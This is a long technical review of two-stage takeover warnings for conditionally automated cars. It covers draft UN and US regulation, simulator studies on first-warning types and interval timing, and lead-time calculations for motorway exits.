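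No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Adoption would therefore come at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The new rules also separate features that need a "fallback user", meaning a driver in reserve, from those that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If a feature needs a fallback user, the car must verify that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

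The drafts take a different approach from No. 157. A co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that they rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use. His remarks are in the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

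The new rules call a handover a "deactivation procedure", but because of this flexibility they do not clearly define when a procedure that the car initiates begins. If the early notice in a two-stage warning counted as the beginning, any duty attached to the procedure would apply from then on.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a corrective amendment for a meeting in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the amendment says that an advance notice telling the fallback user to prepare would not start the procedure. The proposers call such a notice a necessary tool for preparing the user, but their amendment would only allow it, not require it.

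Several other changes proposed by the same group show why the starting point matters. One would suspend non-driving activities provided by the car as soon as the procedure starts, and another would require continuous signals from then on. Without the amendment on advance notice, a manufacturer might have to stop the driver's film and keep a warning going from the first gentle reminder.

| | UN Regulation No. 157 (2023 text) | Amendments proposed for No. 185 |
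|---|---|---|
| Notice before the request | Not required and not forbidden | Does not start the handover procedure |
| First signals | Visual, plus sound or vibration | The same |
| Escalation | Within 4 s | If the driver is not re-engaging within an expected time |
| Easing the warning | Not until the request ends | Once the driver is re-engaging and enough time remains |
| The car's own entertainment | Stops when the request starts | Stops when the procedure starts |
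| No response | Minimum risk manoeuvre, after at least 10 s | Mitigated risk condition, once the time available has run out |

The proposals tie the warning more closely to what the driver is doing than No. 157 does. A driver who has put a phone away and is checking the mirrors would no longer get a full alarm, which fits the evidence that people leave a task in steps. But the manufacturer would have to decide what counts as re-engaging and how long it should take, and the car would have to detect it reliably. A four-second limit is cruder but easy to check.

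None of these amendments is law. The working group that will consider changes to the two texts holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its deadline for draft proposals is January 2029.

### China and the United States

China voted for the global rules and is also writing its own national regulation. Its representative told the UN forum that this regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. A takeover sequence that satisfies the UN text may therefore need changes before a manufacturer can use it in China.

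American federal safety standards do not set a takeover sequence comparable to the one in No. 157. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which is responsible for the standards, began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on how the car communicates with its users. The public can comment on the guidance until at least 31 July 2027.

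The United States also voted for the global rules but may find them hard to adopt unchanged. By law, a federal safety standard must state its requirements in objective terms, and NHTSA says test procedures must be objective too. Fixed limits, like the four and ten seconds in No. 157, would meet that condition more easily than a manufacturer's own argument that its warnings are safe.

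## Choosing what the first warning asks the driver to do

The rules largely let manufacturers decide what the first warning asks the driver to do. It can announce that a takeover request is coming, or tell the driver to prepare for one. If the car cannot yet determine whether a handover will be necessary, the warning can tell the driver to watch the road. It can also invite the driver to take over early, followed by a firm demand if the driver has not done so. Designers should make this choice first, because the best interval, sound and wording depend on what the driver has to do between the two warnings.

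### Four kinds of first warning

"Please monitor" in the table is the wording that Lu, Zhang and colleagues used at their pedestrian crossing. The other wordings are illustrations.

| First warning | Sample wording | What the driver must do | What the car does | Who is responsible for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenotification | "Takeover request in one minute" | Nothing yet | Drives itself at Level 3 | The car |
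| Preparation request | "Automated driving ends in one minute. Stop what you are doing, free your hands and watch the traffic" | Put the other task away and watch, but not steer or brake | Drives itself at Level 3 | The car |
| Monitoring request | "Please monitor" | Watch the road and step in if necessary | Steers and controls its speed, usually at Level 2 | The driver, once the car is at Level 2 |
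| Soft request, followed by a hard one | "Please take over when you are ready", then "Take over now" | Take over at a moment of their choosing before the deadline | Drives itself until the driver takes over | The car, until the driver takes over |

The last column refers to the driving task as SAE International defines it. A court might divide the blame for a crash differently.

Preparation requests and monitoring requests both get the driver to look at the road, but they differ mainly in who is responsible for monitoring it. The car keeps monitoring for hazards after a preparation request, so a driver who ignores the request will only be badly prepared when the takeover request comes. If a driver ignores a monitoring request in a car that has dropped to Level 2, neither the driver nor the car is reliably monitoring for hazards.

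The names researchers use don't always reflect this difference. Some Japanese researchers call their first warning a "request to monitor" even though a takeover always follows it. It is a preparation request in the terms used here.

A Level 3 driver may already take over at any time, and a soft request gives them a reason to do so now. The first alert in the New Hampshire driving game was a soft request. This kind of request is appealing because it lets drivers finish a sentence or wait for a gap in the traffic before taking over, though some will wait for the hard request.

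Another weakness of a soft request is that a driver who responds at once may take control before understanding the traffic. A preparation request avoids this because the car keeps driving while the driver watches. A designer who wants to give drivers the choice could combine the two by asking them to watch the traffic first and take over when they are ready.

### An announcement did not help, but an order did

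Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving*. They compared a single takeover request with three two-stage procedures in a driving simulator. All the takeovers were planned, and drivers had to change lanes after taking control.

One procedure began with a prenotification that a takeover request was coming. Another began with a preparation request, which required drivers to stop other activities and watch the traffic with both hands free for about a minute. The third combined the preparation request with road signs.

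Drivers who received the preparation request reacted faster to the takeover request and failed fewer lane changes than drivers who received a single-stage warning. The road signs improved the results further, but the prenotification alone was ineffective.

At the start of the minute, the drivers looked around busily and widely, but within about 20 to 30 seconds their gaze became steadier and more centred. Hasegawa and colleagues take this shift as a sign that the drivers were building situation awareness. Drivers who heard only an announcement were not told to start doing this, and could reasonably carry on with what they were doing until the takeover request came.

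However, the experiment required drivers to follow the preparation request. The result therefore shows that a minute of preparation helps drivers who do prepare. It provides less evidence about how many drivers would follow the same request in their own cars, where they might want to finish a film.

*HMI and User Education* (2022), a report from SIP-adus, the Japanese government's research programme on automated driving, describes two simulator experiments by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). In the first, 30 people played Tetris while the car drove itself along a motorway. They then had to watch the road for 5, 10, 20 or 55 seconds before a takeover request, and move into the lane for Tokyo after it. The researchers counted a lane change as a success only if the driver completed it without crashing or crossing a yellow line.

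Drivers took about 2.2 seconds to react, no matter how long they had been watching. But those who had watched for 55 seconds changed lanes successfully more often than those who had watched for less time, and about as often as people who had been driving manually. Measuring only reaction time would have missed this benefit of longer preparation.

This is probably consistent with the faster reactions that Hasegawa and colleagues found, since even the 5-second group at AIST had stopped playing and looked up before the request. The first few seconds of preparation are probably enough to speed up a driver's reaction, but a good lane change depends on knowledge of the surrounding traffic, which takes longer to acquire.

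### When drivers are free to ignore the request

AIST's second experiment tested whether drivers would obey the first warning. The researchers told 120 drivers, aged 20 to 64, to drive as they normally would. After the first warning, the drivers could continue their other task if they thought it was safe, and a higher score in that task would earn them extra money. This made the temptation to continue closer to what a driver would face on a real journey.

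Each group of 20 drivers received a different version of the first warning. The simplest was "the automation will turn off soon, please monitor the environment". A second version replaced "soon" with "after 60 seconds", and a third added an alert at 30 seconds and a countdown over the last five seconds. Another group had to put their hands on the wheel as well as watch. The last two groups heard a buzzer whenever they stopped watching, and in one of these groups the car might also carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre.

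The group with their hands on the wheel had the lowest crash rate. Giving the precise time with a countdown also led to fewer crashes and faster lane changes. Neither the buzzer nor the possible minimum risk manoeuvre improved lane changes.

SIP-adus also reports that crashes were significantly less common with a request to monitor than without one. All six groups received a request, so the comparison presumably includes drivers from another experiment. The ranking of the six versions is also uncertain because each group had only 20 drivers.

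The hands-on-wheel result fits the idea that the first warning's effect depends on what it gets the driver to do. Drivers can't easily keep playing a phone game with both hands on the wheel, so this instruction makes them stop the other task, while "please monitor" lets them continue.

It is harder to explain why the buzzer did not help. If watching the road helps, a device that makes drivers watch it should help too. Perhaps most drivers were already watching enough, or perhaps they looked up only long enough to silence the buzzer.

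The countdown succeeded even though it gave drivers only the time left and no new instruction. It may have helped them decide when to stop playing. Its success does not contradict the failure of the bare prenotification, because these drivers had already been told to watch the road. Knowing the time left may be useful mainly to drivers who already know what to do in that time.

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany also found that monitoring the road before a takeover significantly improved driving performance and gaze behaviour, according to SIP-adus' *Task B / WP 3 Research Summary* (2022). Like the AIST experiments, this supports telling drivers to watch the road rather than only alerting them early.

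### Watching with and without hands on the wheel

All of these results, except perhaps Ulm's, come from takeovers that were certain to happen. When a takeover is uncertain, the driver has less reason to obey the warning, which often comes later because it depends on what the car's sensors can detect.

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, tested a monitoring request in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees did a task that occupied their eyes and hands while the car drove itself on a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. Six seconds before the car reached something it could not assess with certainty, it prompted them to monitor. From then on the car still steered and controlled its speed, but the driver was responsible for noticing trouble.

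Each driver met six such situations, and four passed harmlessly. In one of the other two, a person standing by a broken-down car walked into the lane, and in the other, a compressor rolled into it from roadworks. Both hazards started to move two seconds after the monitoring request, which left the driver four seconds to brake or change lanes.

Gold and colleagues told half of the drivers only to watch, and the other half to watch with their hands on the wheel. Some did not follow their instructions, so the researchers grouped the cases by what the drivers actually did. The researchers left out drivers who had spotted the situation before the request. A separate group of 16 people drove the same route manually.

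| | Watching only | Watching with hands on the wheel | Driving manually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases analysed | 33 | 20 | 25 |
| Average time from the hazard's first movement to the driver's first input | 2.24 s | 1.94 s | 1.70 s |
| Cases in which the driver did nothing | 10 (30%) | 2 (10%) | 0 |

Having hands on the wheel seems to have helped, but neither the 0.3-second difference nor the difference in how many drivers intervened was statistically significant. Drivers who chose to hold the wheel may also have been more cautious to begin with, which weakens the comparison. They looked at the road sooner after the request, a statistically significant difference. Gold and colleagues suggest that the instruction to hold the wheel may have conveyed more urgency.

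The drivers who did nothing are more worrying. They had been told to watch, and in most cases they had a clear view of a person or machine entering their lane. Some expected the car to deal with it. A monitoring request transfers responsibility to the driver in a word or two, and a driver whose car has just driven competently for ten minutes may not realize that anything has changed.

Two seconds of watching also did little to make drivers respond faster. From their earlier work on takeover requests, Gold and colleagues expected drivers with six seconds' notice to intervene after about 2.5 seconds. Drivers in this experiment intervened 2.11 seconds after the hazard moved, which the researchers regard as a small improvement. The comparison favors the monitoring request, because these drivers had only four seconds left, and people with less time tend to act faster anyway.

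The participants rated the monitoring request as comfortable and useful, but did not rate it as very safe. They preferred it to getting a full takeover request every time. This is an advantage if most situations the car flags are harmless, but it depends on drivers stepping in when one is not.

In an experiment on assisted driving, drivers crashed equally often with and without their hands on the wheel. They had to supervise the car throughout, and no alert preceded the hazard. The benefit in the Japanese and German simulators may therefore come partly from the instruction, which interrupts the other task, and not just from hand position.

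UN Regulation No. 157 lets an attentive driver end a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel. If the first warning asks for hands on the wheel, a driver who is already holding it and looking ahead when the request begins might receive control immediately, without deliberately taking it. A designer could avoid this by asking for free hands at the first warning and hands on the wheel at the second, or by requiring a clearer action to confirm the takeover.

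### Is it the order or just the early notice?

These experiments suggest that a first warning works mainly because of what it requires the driver to do. The best evidence is the failure of the prenotification, which gave drivers early notice but did not require them to prepare.

Some two-stage designs seem to challenge this claim because their first warning asks drivers to do very little. One study of warning intervals used only the words "attention please". The phrase does not tell drivers to put down a phone, or even what to attend to, but many people would probably look up at the road. If drivers then take over better, the improvement may still come from what they did after the warning. The claim would be in doubt only if such a warning helped drivers who had neither looked up nor freed their hands.

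*When there is no rush to take over* reports a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers approached motorway exits with either a single takeover request or a request in three stages, which were information, a warning and a command. With the staged request, drivers looked at the road sooner, spent less time preparing and took over faster. Because the first stage was information, this result appears to contradict the finding that a prenotification does not help, but the improvement may have come from the warning in the second stage.

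*Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023) found that staged requests also made drivers less likely to switch back and forth between another activity and the road before taking over, and shortened their preparation. This fits the idea that the early stages work by getting drivers to stop the other activity.

A Japanese interface from 2018 prepares the driver in two zones on the approach to the handover, which are meant to restore awareness of driving and of speed. The car guides the driver with a voice, an alarm, a head-up display (which projects information into the driver's view of the road) and the interior lights. Handovers were smoother and safer than with an interface that used only the alarm and head-up display. Its designers consider the zones important, but the two interfaces differed in several ways, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the zones alone.

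Drivers seem able to learn that an early alert and a late one mean different things. In a Japanese-language simulator study, Nonoyama, Takahashi and Karikawa (2025) combined an advisory alert, given when there was time to spare, with a reliable alert, given when there was not. Eye tracking showed that drivers responded differently to the two. A monitoring request depends on this distinction, because the driver has to take it seriously without treating it as a demand to take over.

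If the driver's behaviour matters most, the car should check it. *Determining the onset of driver's preparatory action for take-over in automated driving* (2024) describes a method for detecting when a driver starts to prepare. On 300 takeovers by 30 people, the method classified preparatory actions with 93.9% accuracy and located their start to within 0.15 seconds. A car using this method could repeat a preparation request the driver ignored, or issue the takeover request earlier. Given AIST's result with the buzzer, designers should not assume that repeated reminders will improve the takeover itself.

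### Matching the first warning to the takeover

Sato's distinction between planned and unplanned takeovers, in *Human Factors Research on the Transition from Automated to Manual driving*, helps with this choice. Before a planned takeover, the car can encourage an "attentive phase" in which the driver stops other activities and takes in the surroundings. In an unplanned takeover, the request has to come first, and the car can only check afterwards that the driver is attentive.

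The guide below adds the uncertain cases that lie between these two.

| Type of takeover | First warning to choose | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, with a lane change or other traffic to deal with | Preparation request | State the time left, and tell the driver to stop the other task, free both hands and watch the traffic |
| Planned, on a quiet and simple stretch of road | Preparation request, or a soft request that also tells the driver to watch first | The soft request needs rules that allow a gentle request to last, which No. 157 does not |
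| Uncertain, such as a place that the map marks as difficult | Monitoring request, preferably with hands on the wheel | Tell the driver when the need to watch has passed. If the car drops to Level 2, the rules must allow it and the driver must know |
| Unplanned, when the car detects a limit it cannot handle | None | Give the takeover request at once |

The guide does not include a prenotification because it did not improve takeovers by itself. A system could still give one as a courtesy several minutes before a motorway exit, so that the driver does not start another episode, as long as a preparation request follows.

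## How to time the two warnings

The designer of a two-stage warning must choose the lead time of the second warning, which is the takeover request, and the interval between the two warnings. It makes sense to choose the lead time first, because a driver who gets the takeover request too late may hit the obstacle or miss the exit, however well they have prepared. Errors in the interval are usually less serious. If it is too short, the driver is less prepared than they could have been. If it is too long, the first warning interrupts their reading earlier than necessary, or they have time to go back to it before the second.

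### How much time the takeover request must leave

A takeover request must leave the driver enough time to respond and then complete the manoeuvre. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, divide this time into three parts. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. A "safety buffer" then lasts until the driver has finished braking or changing lanes. Any time left over is a "comfort buffer", in which the driver has nothing urgent to do.

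Designers should be reluctant to shorten the second warning's lead time just because a first warning precedes it. Spare time before the takeover request helps only drivers who use it to prepare. Liang and colleagues compare the comfort buffer to the first stage of a two-stage warning because neither requires immediate action, but the buffer is spare time after the manoeuvre, so it also protects a driver who ignored the first warning and starts late.

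Many experiments use a lead time of 7 seconds, which goes back to the 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. Liang and colleagues point out in their review that drivers in that study had poor situation awareness even with 7 seconds. The review also lists eleven studies whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Nine of them compared several lead times, and in six of those nine the researchers recommended the longest one they had tried. Such a result shows that 7 seconds is better than 4, for example, but not that 7 is enough. Wan and Wu, who tested lead times up to 60 seconds, considered 10 acceptable.

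The 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues shows how much traffic matters. In a simulator, 57 people did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. Seven seconds before a crash site, the car signalled them to take over and change lanes. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic participants braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt they had less time. A harder memory task also reduced their safety margin, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or how much time they wanted.

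Participants did best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after their first input, and Liang and colleagues suggest this as the best buffer. But every request gave participants 7 seconds, so those with 5 to 6 seconds left had reacted within 1 or 2. They may have done best because they were better drivers or met easier traffic. The experiment also cannot show whether a buffer of 8 seconds would have been better, because no participant had that long.

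The participants generally wanted more than 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues grouped them by takeover time and fitted a line to their preferences:

preferred lead time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

For a driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, this gives about 8.5 seconds.

Even that may be too short if the driver must have the car steady when it reaches the limit. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two simulator experiments on a city road. Drivers' speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 seconds after they took over, while their heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Adding 2.7 seconds of takeover time gives a lead time of about 11 to 13 seconds. Drivers probably don't need that long to steer round a stationary lorry on an empty road, but it would help before a sharply curved slip road.

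### Three, five, seven or nine seconds between warnings

The most detailed study of the interval between the two warnings is *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021). In a simulator, 32 drivers played Tetris on a phone while the car drove itself at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane carriageway. So that drivers would take both tasks seriously, the researchers offered prizes for a combined score, weighted 60% on the takeover and 40% on the game.

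After 3 or 4 minutes, the car approached a broken-down truck, obstacles, a crash or roadworks. The hazard blocked two of the three lanes, and there was no other traffic. A voice first said "attention please" to cue the drivers to look at the road. When the car was 7 seconds from the hazard, the voice said "take over please". Each driver experienced intervals of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds between the two messages.

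The table gives the averages. The third and fifth rows follow from the others by subtraction.

| | 3 s interval | 5 s interval | 7 s interval | 9 s interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time of the first warning | 10 s | 12 s | 14 s | 16 s |
| Hands on the wheel, after the first warning | 3.30 s | 3.64 s | 4.37 s | 5.39 s |
| Hands on the wheel, relative to the second warning | 0.30 s after | 1.36 s before | 2.63 s before | 3.61 s before |
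| Takeover time, after the second warning | 1.52 s | 1.15 s | 1.25 s | 1.52 s |
| Time left at the first input | 5.48 s | 5.85 s | 5.75 s | 5.48 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.53 m/s² | 1.62 m/s² | 1.48 m/s² | 1.61 m/s² |
| Situation awareness score | 23.7 | 26.5 | 25.5 | 25.9 |
| Rating of the interval (8 is just right, lower is too long) | 9.7 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

Drivers took over fastest at 5 and 7 seconds, and more slowly at shorter and longer timings. Zhang and colleagues recommend 5 seconds because drivers also responded quickly with their hands and had good awareness at that timing.

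Takeovers were slower at 3 seconds because the drivers were still getting ready when the takeover request came. On average, their hands reached the wheel 0.3 seconds after this second warning. At 5 seconds, their hands were already on the wheel when it came. The drivers' awareness scores were also lowest at 3 seconds.

The reason they slowed down again at 9 seconds is less clear. By then their hands had been on the wheel for 3.6 seconds on average, and their awareness was about as good as at 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drivers' attention had wandered and had to return, but they report no eye-tracking data that could confirm this. A later experiment by another group, J. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Liang and colleagues, offers some support. In that study, which favoured 7 seconds, a 9-second interval led drivers to pay more attention to their other task.

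The choice of interval made little practical difference. Drivers responded fastest on average with the five-second interval, but the averages differed by at most 0.37 seconds, or about 10 metres at 100 km/h. Drivers still had more than 5 seconds left in every condition, and all of them avoided the hazard. Maximum acceleration did not differ significantly, so the quicker responses did not make the manoeuvre measurably smoother.

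The participants were also unusual drivers, aged 19 to 26, who had driven only about 206 km each in the previous year. More experienced drivers might assess the road faster or be more willing to finish a game first.

The effect of the interval also varied with personality. Zhang and colleagues split the drivers by their scores on a questionnaire about neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and tension. The more anxious half took over about equally fast at every interval, so the U-shape came from the calmer half. One sentence in the results says the anxious drivers were slower than the calmer ones at 3 and 9 seconds, but the discussion and the overall averages suggest the opposite.

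Zhang and colleagues recommend longer intervals for anxious drivers, who reported poor awareness at 3 seconds. But these drivers reported better awareness at 5 seconds than at 7, so the data support giving them more than 3 seconds, but not much more than 5.

The empty road is a more serious limitation. In a second experiment, *How to Determine the Time-Intervals of Two-Stage Warning Systems* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), members of the same team tested the same four intervals with no traffic and with 20 vehicles per kilometre. Intervals of 5 and 7 seconds again did best overall, but drivers' responses and the benefits of each interval differed between the two traffic densities.

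### Why 5 seconds and 55 seconds can both be right

The AIST experiment in Japan suggests a much longer interval. Drivers who had watched the road for 55 seconds changed lanes about as well as manual drivers, but those who had watched it for 20 seconds or less did not.

One reason for the difference is the manoeuvre. Drivers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had to see which lane was free and steer into it. The AIST drivers, who faced ten traffic patterns, had to find the right lane, look for a gap and judge whether a car behind would close it. That judgement depends on the speeds of the other cars, which people take longest to grasp.

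The two experiments also used different measures of success. At AIST, watching for longer improved drivers' lane changes but not their reaction times. Zhang and colleagues' drivers were on an empty road, so that experiment could not test whether longer watching improves lane changes in traffic.

Where drivers looked does not fully explain why 55 seconds of monitoring worked better than 20. According to Sato, the share of time drivers spent looking ahead rose for roughly the first 5 to 20 seconds after the request to monitor. In the 55-second group, it was stable at about 70% by the takeover request. Hasegawa and colleagues saw gaze settle over a similar period. If settled gaze were enough, 20 seconds should have worked nearly as well as 55.

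Drivers may learn most about the traffic after their gaze has settled. Sato counts a driver as properly attentive only once the gaze pattern has been stable for more than a few seconds, so the shortest useful interval would be somewhat above 20 seconds. The experiment did not test 30 or 40 seconds, so it doesn't show whether drivers need nearly the whole minute.

An interval of 5 to 7 seconds is therefore reasonable when the driver only has to avoid a simple hazard. For a lane change in traffic, the evidence supports an interval of more than 20 seconds, and perhaps as much as a minute.

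### Motorway exits allow longer notice

Intervals that long are possible before a motorway exit because the car knows its route. Tan and Zhang (2022), in *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, describe how people in their online experiment used such notice. Participants played a number puzzle on their phones until a single takeover request came, 6 to 60 seconds before the exit. They then watched a video of the road and pressed the space bar when they felt able to take over. The video then froze, and they answered twelve questions about two nearby cars and about their own car's speed and indicator.

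On average, participants answered 64% of the questions correctly with 6 seconds' notice, 84% with 16 seconds and 67% with 60 seconds. Some people took over before they had understood the scene, and those who took over with more time to spare tended to score lower, so the drop at 60 seconds does not mean that long notice damages awareness. Tan and Zhang allowed for this in setting their range of 16 to 30 seconds, which they narrow to 25 to 30 when they also count participants' ratings of readiness, workload and trust.

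Many participants took over later the more notice they had, and this trend had not levelled off at 60 seconds. Participants missed the exit in 35 of 360 trials. Their average error in estimating the distance to the exit also grew, from 42 metres with 6 seconds' notice to 306 metres with 60. According to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers*, long notice can also make drivers misjudge the urgency of the situation. A second warning close to the exit would correct that misjudgement.

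These figures apply to an easy exit, where the simulated car had already moved into the exit lane and traffic was light, at about 7 vehicles per kilometre in each lane. A driver who still had to change lanes would probably need longer, as the AIST drivers did.

A single early request also does not guarantee that drivers will prepare for long. Tan and Zhang summarise a study by Langlois and Soualmi in which drivers got a request 30 seconds before they had to change lanes for an exit. They took control after 5.1 seconds on average, so they had little time to look around first. With a first warning to watch the road but not yet steer, drivers could spend more of those 30 seconds preparing.

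Some researchers have warned drivers in two or more stages before an exit. Holländer and Pfleging displayed a notice 60 seconds before the exit and gave the takeover request less than 10 seconds before it. Their drivers took over 2.8 seconds after the request on average, but the slowest needed 8.9 seconds, nearly all the time available. Wörle and colleagues gave alerts at 60, 15, 11 and 7 seconds, followed by an emergency stop. Drivers took over between 3.3 and 50.4 seconds after the first alert.

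Intervals of 15 to 20 seconds also have some support. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) summarises an experiment by van der Heiden and colleagues in which an alert came 20 seconds before the takeover request. Drivers braked sooner after the request and had lower heart rates. In another study it summarises, people generally preferred a system with an early alert to systems without one. The early alert explained the situation 30 seconds ahead, and the takeover request came 15 seconds ahead.

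### From seconds to metres

When lead times are given in seconds, it can be easy to overlook how far ahead a car needs information about a problem. At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres every second.

| Lead time | Distance at 100 km/h | How the car could know |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 194 m | Its own long-range sensors, if nothing blocks the view |
| 12 s | 333 m | A map, a traffic report or a message from another vehicle; its own sensors only in the best case |
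| 60 s | 1,667 m | A map, a traffic report or a message from another vehicle |

Long-range automotive radars and lidars (laser scanners) typically detect a vehicle at about 200 to 300 metres in good conditions. A bend, heavy rain or a lorry in front can sharply reduce this range.

The 12-second row applies to Zhang and colleagues' recommended design, because its 5-second interval and 7-second lead time add up to 12 seconds. Their simulation assumed that the car had information about a broken-down truck 333 metres away. A real car that relied on its own sensors would often detect the truck too late to give both warnings, and UN Regulation No. 157 would require the car to request a takeover at once. The 5-second result is therefore most useful for hazards known in advance, such as roadworks in a traffic report.

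The same limit applies to uncertain takeovers. When only the sensors can confirm the hazard, the longest lead time for the second warning is the sensor range divided by the car's speed. With a range of 200 metres, this is 7.2 seconds at 100 km/h and 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h. A map can allow an earlier first warning, but it doesn't extend this limit on the second.

Before a planned exit, sensor range matters much less, and the rules set the latest moment for the second warning. If the driver does not respond, the car must have room to wait 10 seconds and then stop before the exit, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the calculation is:

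distance covered in 10 seconds = 36.1 × 10 = 361 m

distance covered while braking = 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 m

total = 361 + 163 = 524 m

At its original speed, the car would cover 524 metres in 14.5 seconds, so the second warning needs a lead time of at least 14.5 seconds. Stopping takes longer, about 19 seconds, because the car slows down on the way. For any speed *v* in metres per second, the shortest lead time is 10 + *v*/8 seconds.

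| Speed | Shortest lead time before a planned exit | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 12.1 s | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.5 s | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 14.5 s | 524 m |

The usual laboratory lead time of 7 seconds is about half of what an approved car needs before an exit at 100 km/h. Experiments that use it can still show how drivers prepare between two warnings, but a manufacturer could not copy their timing for a planned exit.

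A cautious designer would request the takeover even earlier. If the car braked at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentler on passengers and the traffic behind, the shortest lead time at 130 km/h would rise to 19 seconds, or 687 metres. The designer would also need to add a margin for error in the car's position on the map.

The calculation also covers only the driver who does nothing. A driver who responds may have to cross into the exit lane. If the request comes at 14.5 seconds and the driver takes the average 2.7 seconds to take over, about 11.8 seconds, or 426 metres, remain to find a gap. If the car cannot change lanes by itself, it should probably issue the request sooner.

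The designer can then add the interval between the two requests. At 130 km/h, a preparation request 20 seconds before the takeover request would come 34.5 seconds, or about 1.2 km, before the exit. With a one-minute interval, it would come 74.5 seconds, or about 2.7 km, before the exit. If a driver switches the automation on 2 km before the exit, the one-minute interval is too long, and the car has to shorten it or leave the automation off.

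A shorter interval between the two warnings may be enough for an exit that needs no lane change. Tan and Zhang's 25 to 30 seconds is the total time from the first alert to the exit, so if the takeover request came about 15 seconds before the exit, the interval would be 10 to 15 seconds.

### Fitting the timing to the driver and the traffic

Any fixed timing is too short for some drivers and longer than others need. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive scheme that adds a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The buffer is 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Both values come from what their participants preferred. The car would request the takeover 8.35 seconds ahead for a driver likely to need 2 seconds, and 10.3 seconds ahead for one likely to need 5 seconds.

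The rule has an odd jump around the 3-second mark. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.4. The straight line that Liang and colleagues fitted to the same preferences has no such jump, so it may be the better basis for a real system.

On average, the rule came 13% closer than a fixed 7 seconds to the lead times participants said they wanted. But all the participants drove with 7 seconds and then said how much more or less time they would have liked, so none of them experienced the rule. Tests with drivers who use it are still needed to show whether a changing lead time makes takeovers safer or just makes the car harder to predict.

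A car can measure traffic more easily than it can predict how quickly the driver will respond. Gomaa and colleagues compared lead times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds and suggest a longer one in heavy traffic, whatever the car's speed. This fits with what Liang and colleagues found, which is that denser traffic made a 7-second lead time feel shorter and led drivers to brake harder.

In a planned takeover, it is usually better to adapt the interval between the two warnings than the lead time of the second. The rules set a minimum for that lead time, while a map lets the car vary the timing of the first warning widely. The car could give its preparation request a minute ahead in dense traffic and half a minute ahead on a quiet road, but always request the takeover at the same distance from the exit. Drivers would then learn that the second warning always leaves them the same amount of time.

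A car can also gain time by slowing down. Yao (2021), in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested a simulated car that began to slow automatically when it requested a takeover. Drivers responded no faster, but they had more time left when they did, and their braking improved. A car covers 194 metres in 7 seconds at 100 km/h and in 8.75 seconds at 80 km/h. Slowing down is most useful when the car detects a problem late, though drivers behind must have enough time to react.

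Predicting what other drivers will do gains much less time. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* (Zu, Cai and Li, 2026) reports that a new risk measure raised the warning time for lane-change conflicts from 0.86 to 1.84 seconds in computer simulations. A model by Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted risky interactions, such as another car cutting in, up to 0.78 seconds ahead. Both times are too short for even a 3-second interval, so a car that predicts a cut-in this way has time for one urgent warning at most, and may have to brake before the driver can respond.

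## Designing the sounds, words and displays of each stage

The first warning has to get the attention of a driver absorbed in a film but should not make them grab the wheel, while the second has to make them take the wheel promptly. Both warnings come from the same loudspeakers and screens, often within a minute of each other, so the designer needs to reserve some signals for the second.

There is no standard pair of signals for the two stages. Jansen, Tinga and colleagues (2022), in *Devil in the details*, reviewed the signals researchers have used for takeover requests and found no predominant design. They also found that papers often omit details of the signals, so it is hard to tell which feature made a successful request work.

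### Tones and pulse rate

Sound suits the first warning because it reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) notes that visual signals are less effective when the driver is doing another visual task.

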